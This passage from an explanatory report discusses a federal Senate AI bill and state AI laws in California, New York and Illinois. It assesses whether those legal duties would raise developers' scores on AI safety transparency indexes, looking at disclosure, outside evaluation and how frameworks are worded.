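Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a stronger Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and again override state laws. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement and that Trump still opposed regulation.

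So the state laws remain in place for now, and their number has grown. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with such laws in October: California, New York and Illinois. A federal law could still replace all three, and whether companies then disclosed more or less would depend on which bill passed.

### Would legal duties raise the risk scores?

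State AI laws would probably raise the scores a little. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Meta and Google had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so its requirement to publish one adds little. IBM has no framework and would gain more from publishing one, but its Granite models are too small for the law to require it.

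A covered company could gain a few points on the Stanford index by meeting California's requirements. The law protects whistleblowers, calls for companies to secure their weights, and makes them disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Meta missed the points on all three subjects for Llama 4. To earn them, it would have to do more than comply with the law. It would also have to publish enough detail to satisfy the scorers, for instance by naming the evaluators.

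The law is less likely to make developers publish numerical results from risk tests or measurements of how well safeguards work, which are the scarcest information on the index. Developers can summarise an assessment in words, so a conclusion without figures might well satisfy the law. Meta published such a conclusion for Llama 4, and the Stanford scorers gave it no credit.

California's definition of risk is also narrow. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* puts the threshold for a catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Discrimination, leaks of personal data and most of the other harms IBM measured would rarely reach that level. The law could therefore lead companies to disclose more about weapons and cyberattacks but leave them free to say nothing about everyday harms.

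Fines may make frameworks vaguer, because a developer that California can fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Google softened its framework in September 2025, the same month that Newsom signed SB 53, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason. A framework written vaguely to avoid fines could satisfy the law and still score worse with SaferAI.

Outside evaluation would do more, because a company has less control over what an independent tester finds. California and New York both considered requiring it but dropped the requirement, while Illinois kept it. How useful these evaluations are to researchers and people who download open models will depend largely on whether the findings are published or only the fact that an evaluation took place.
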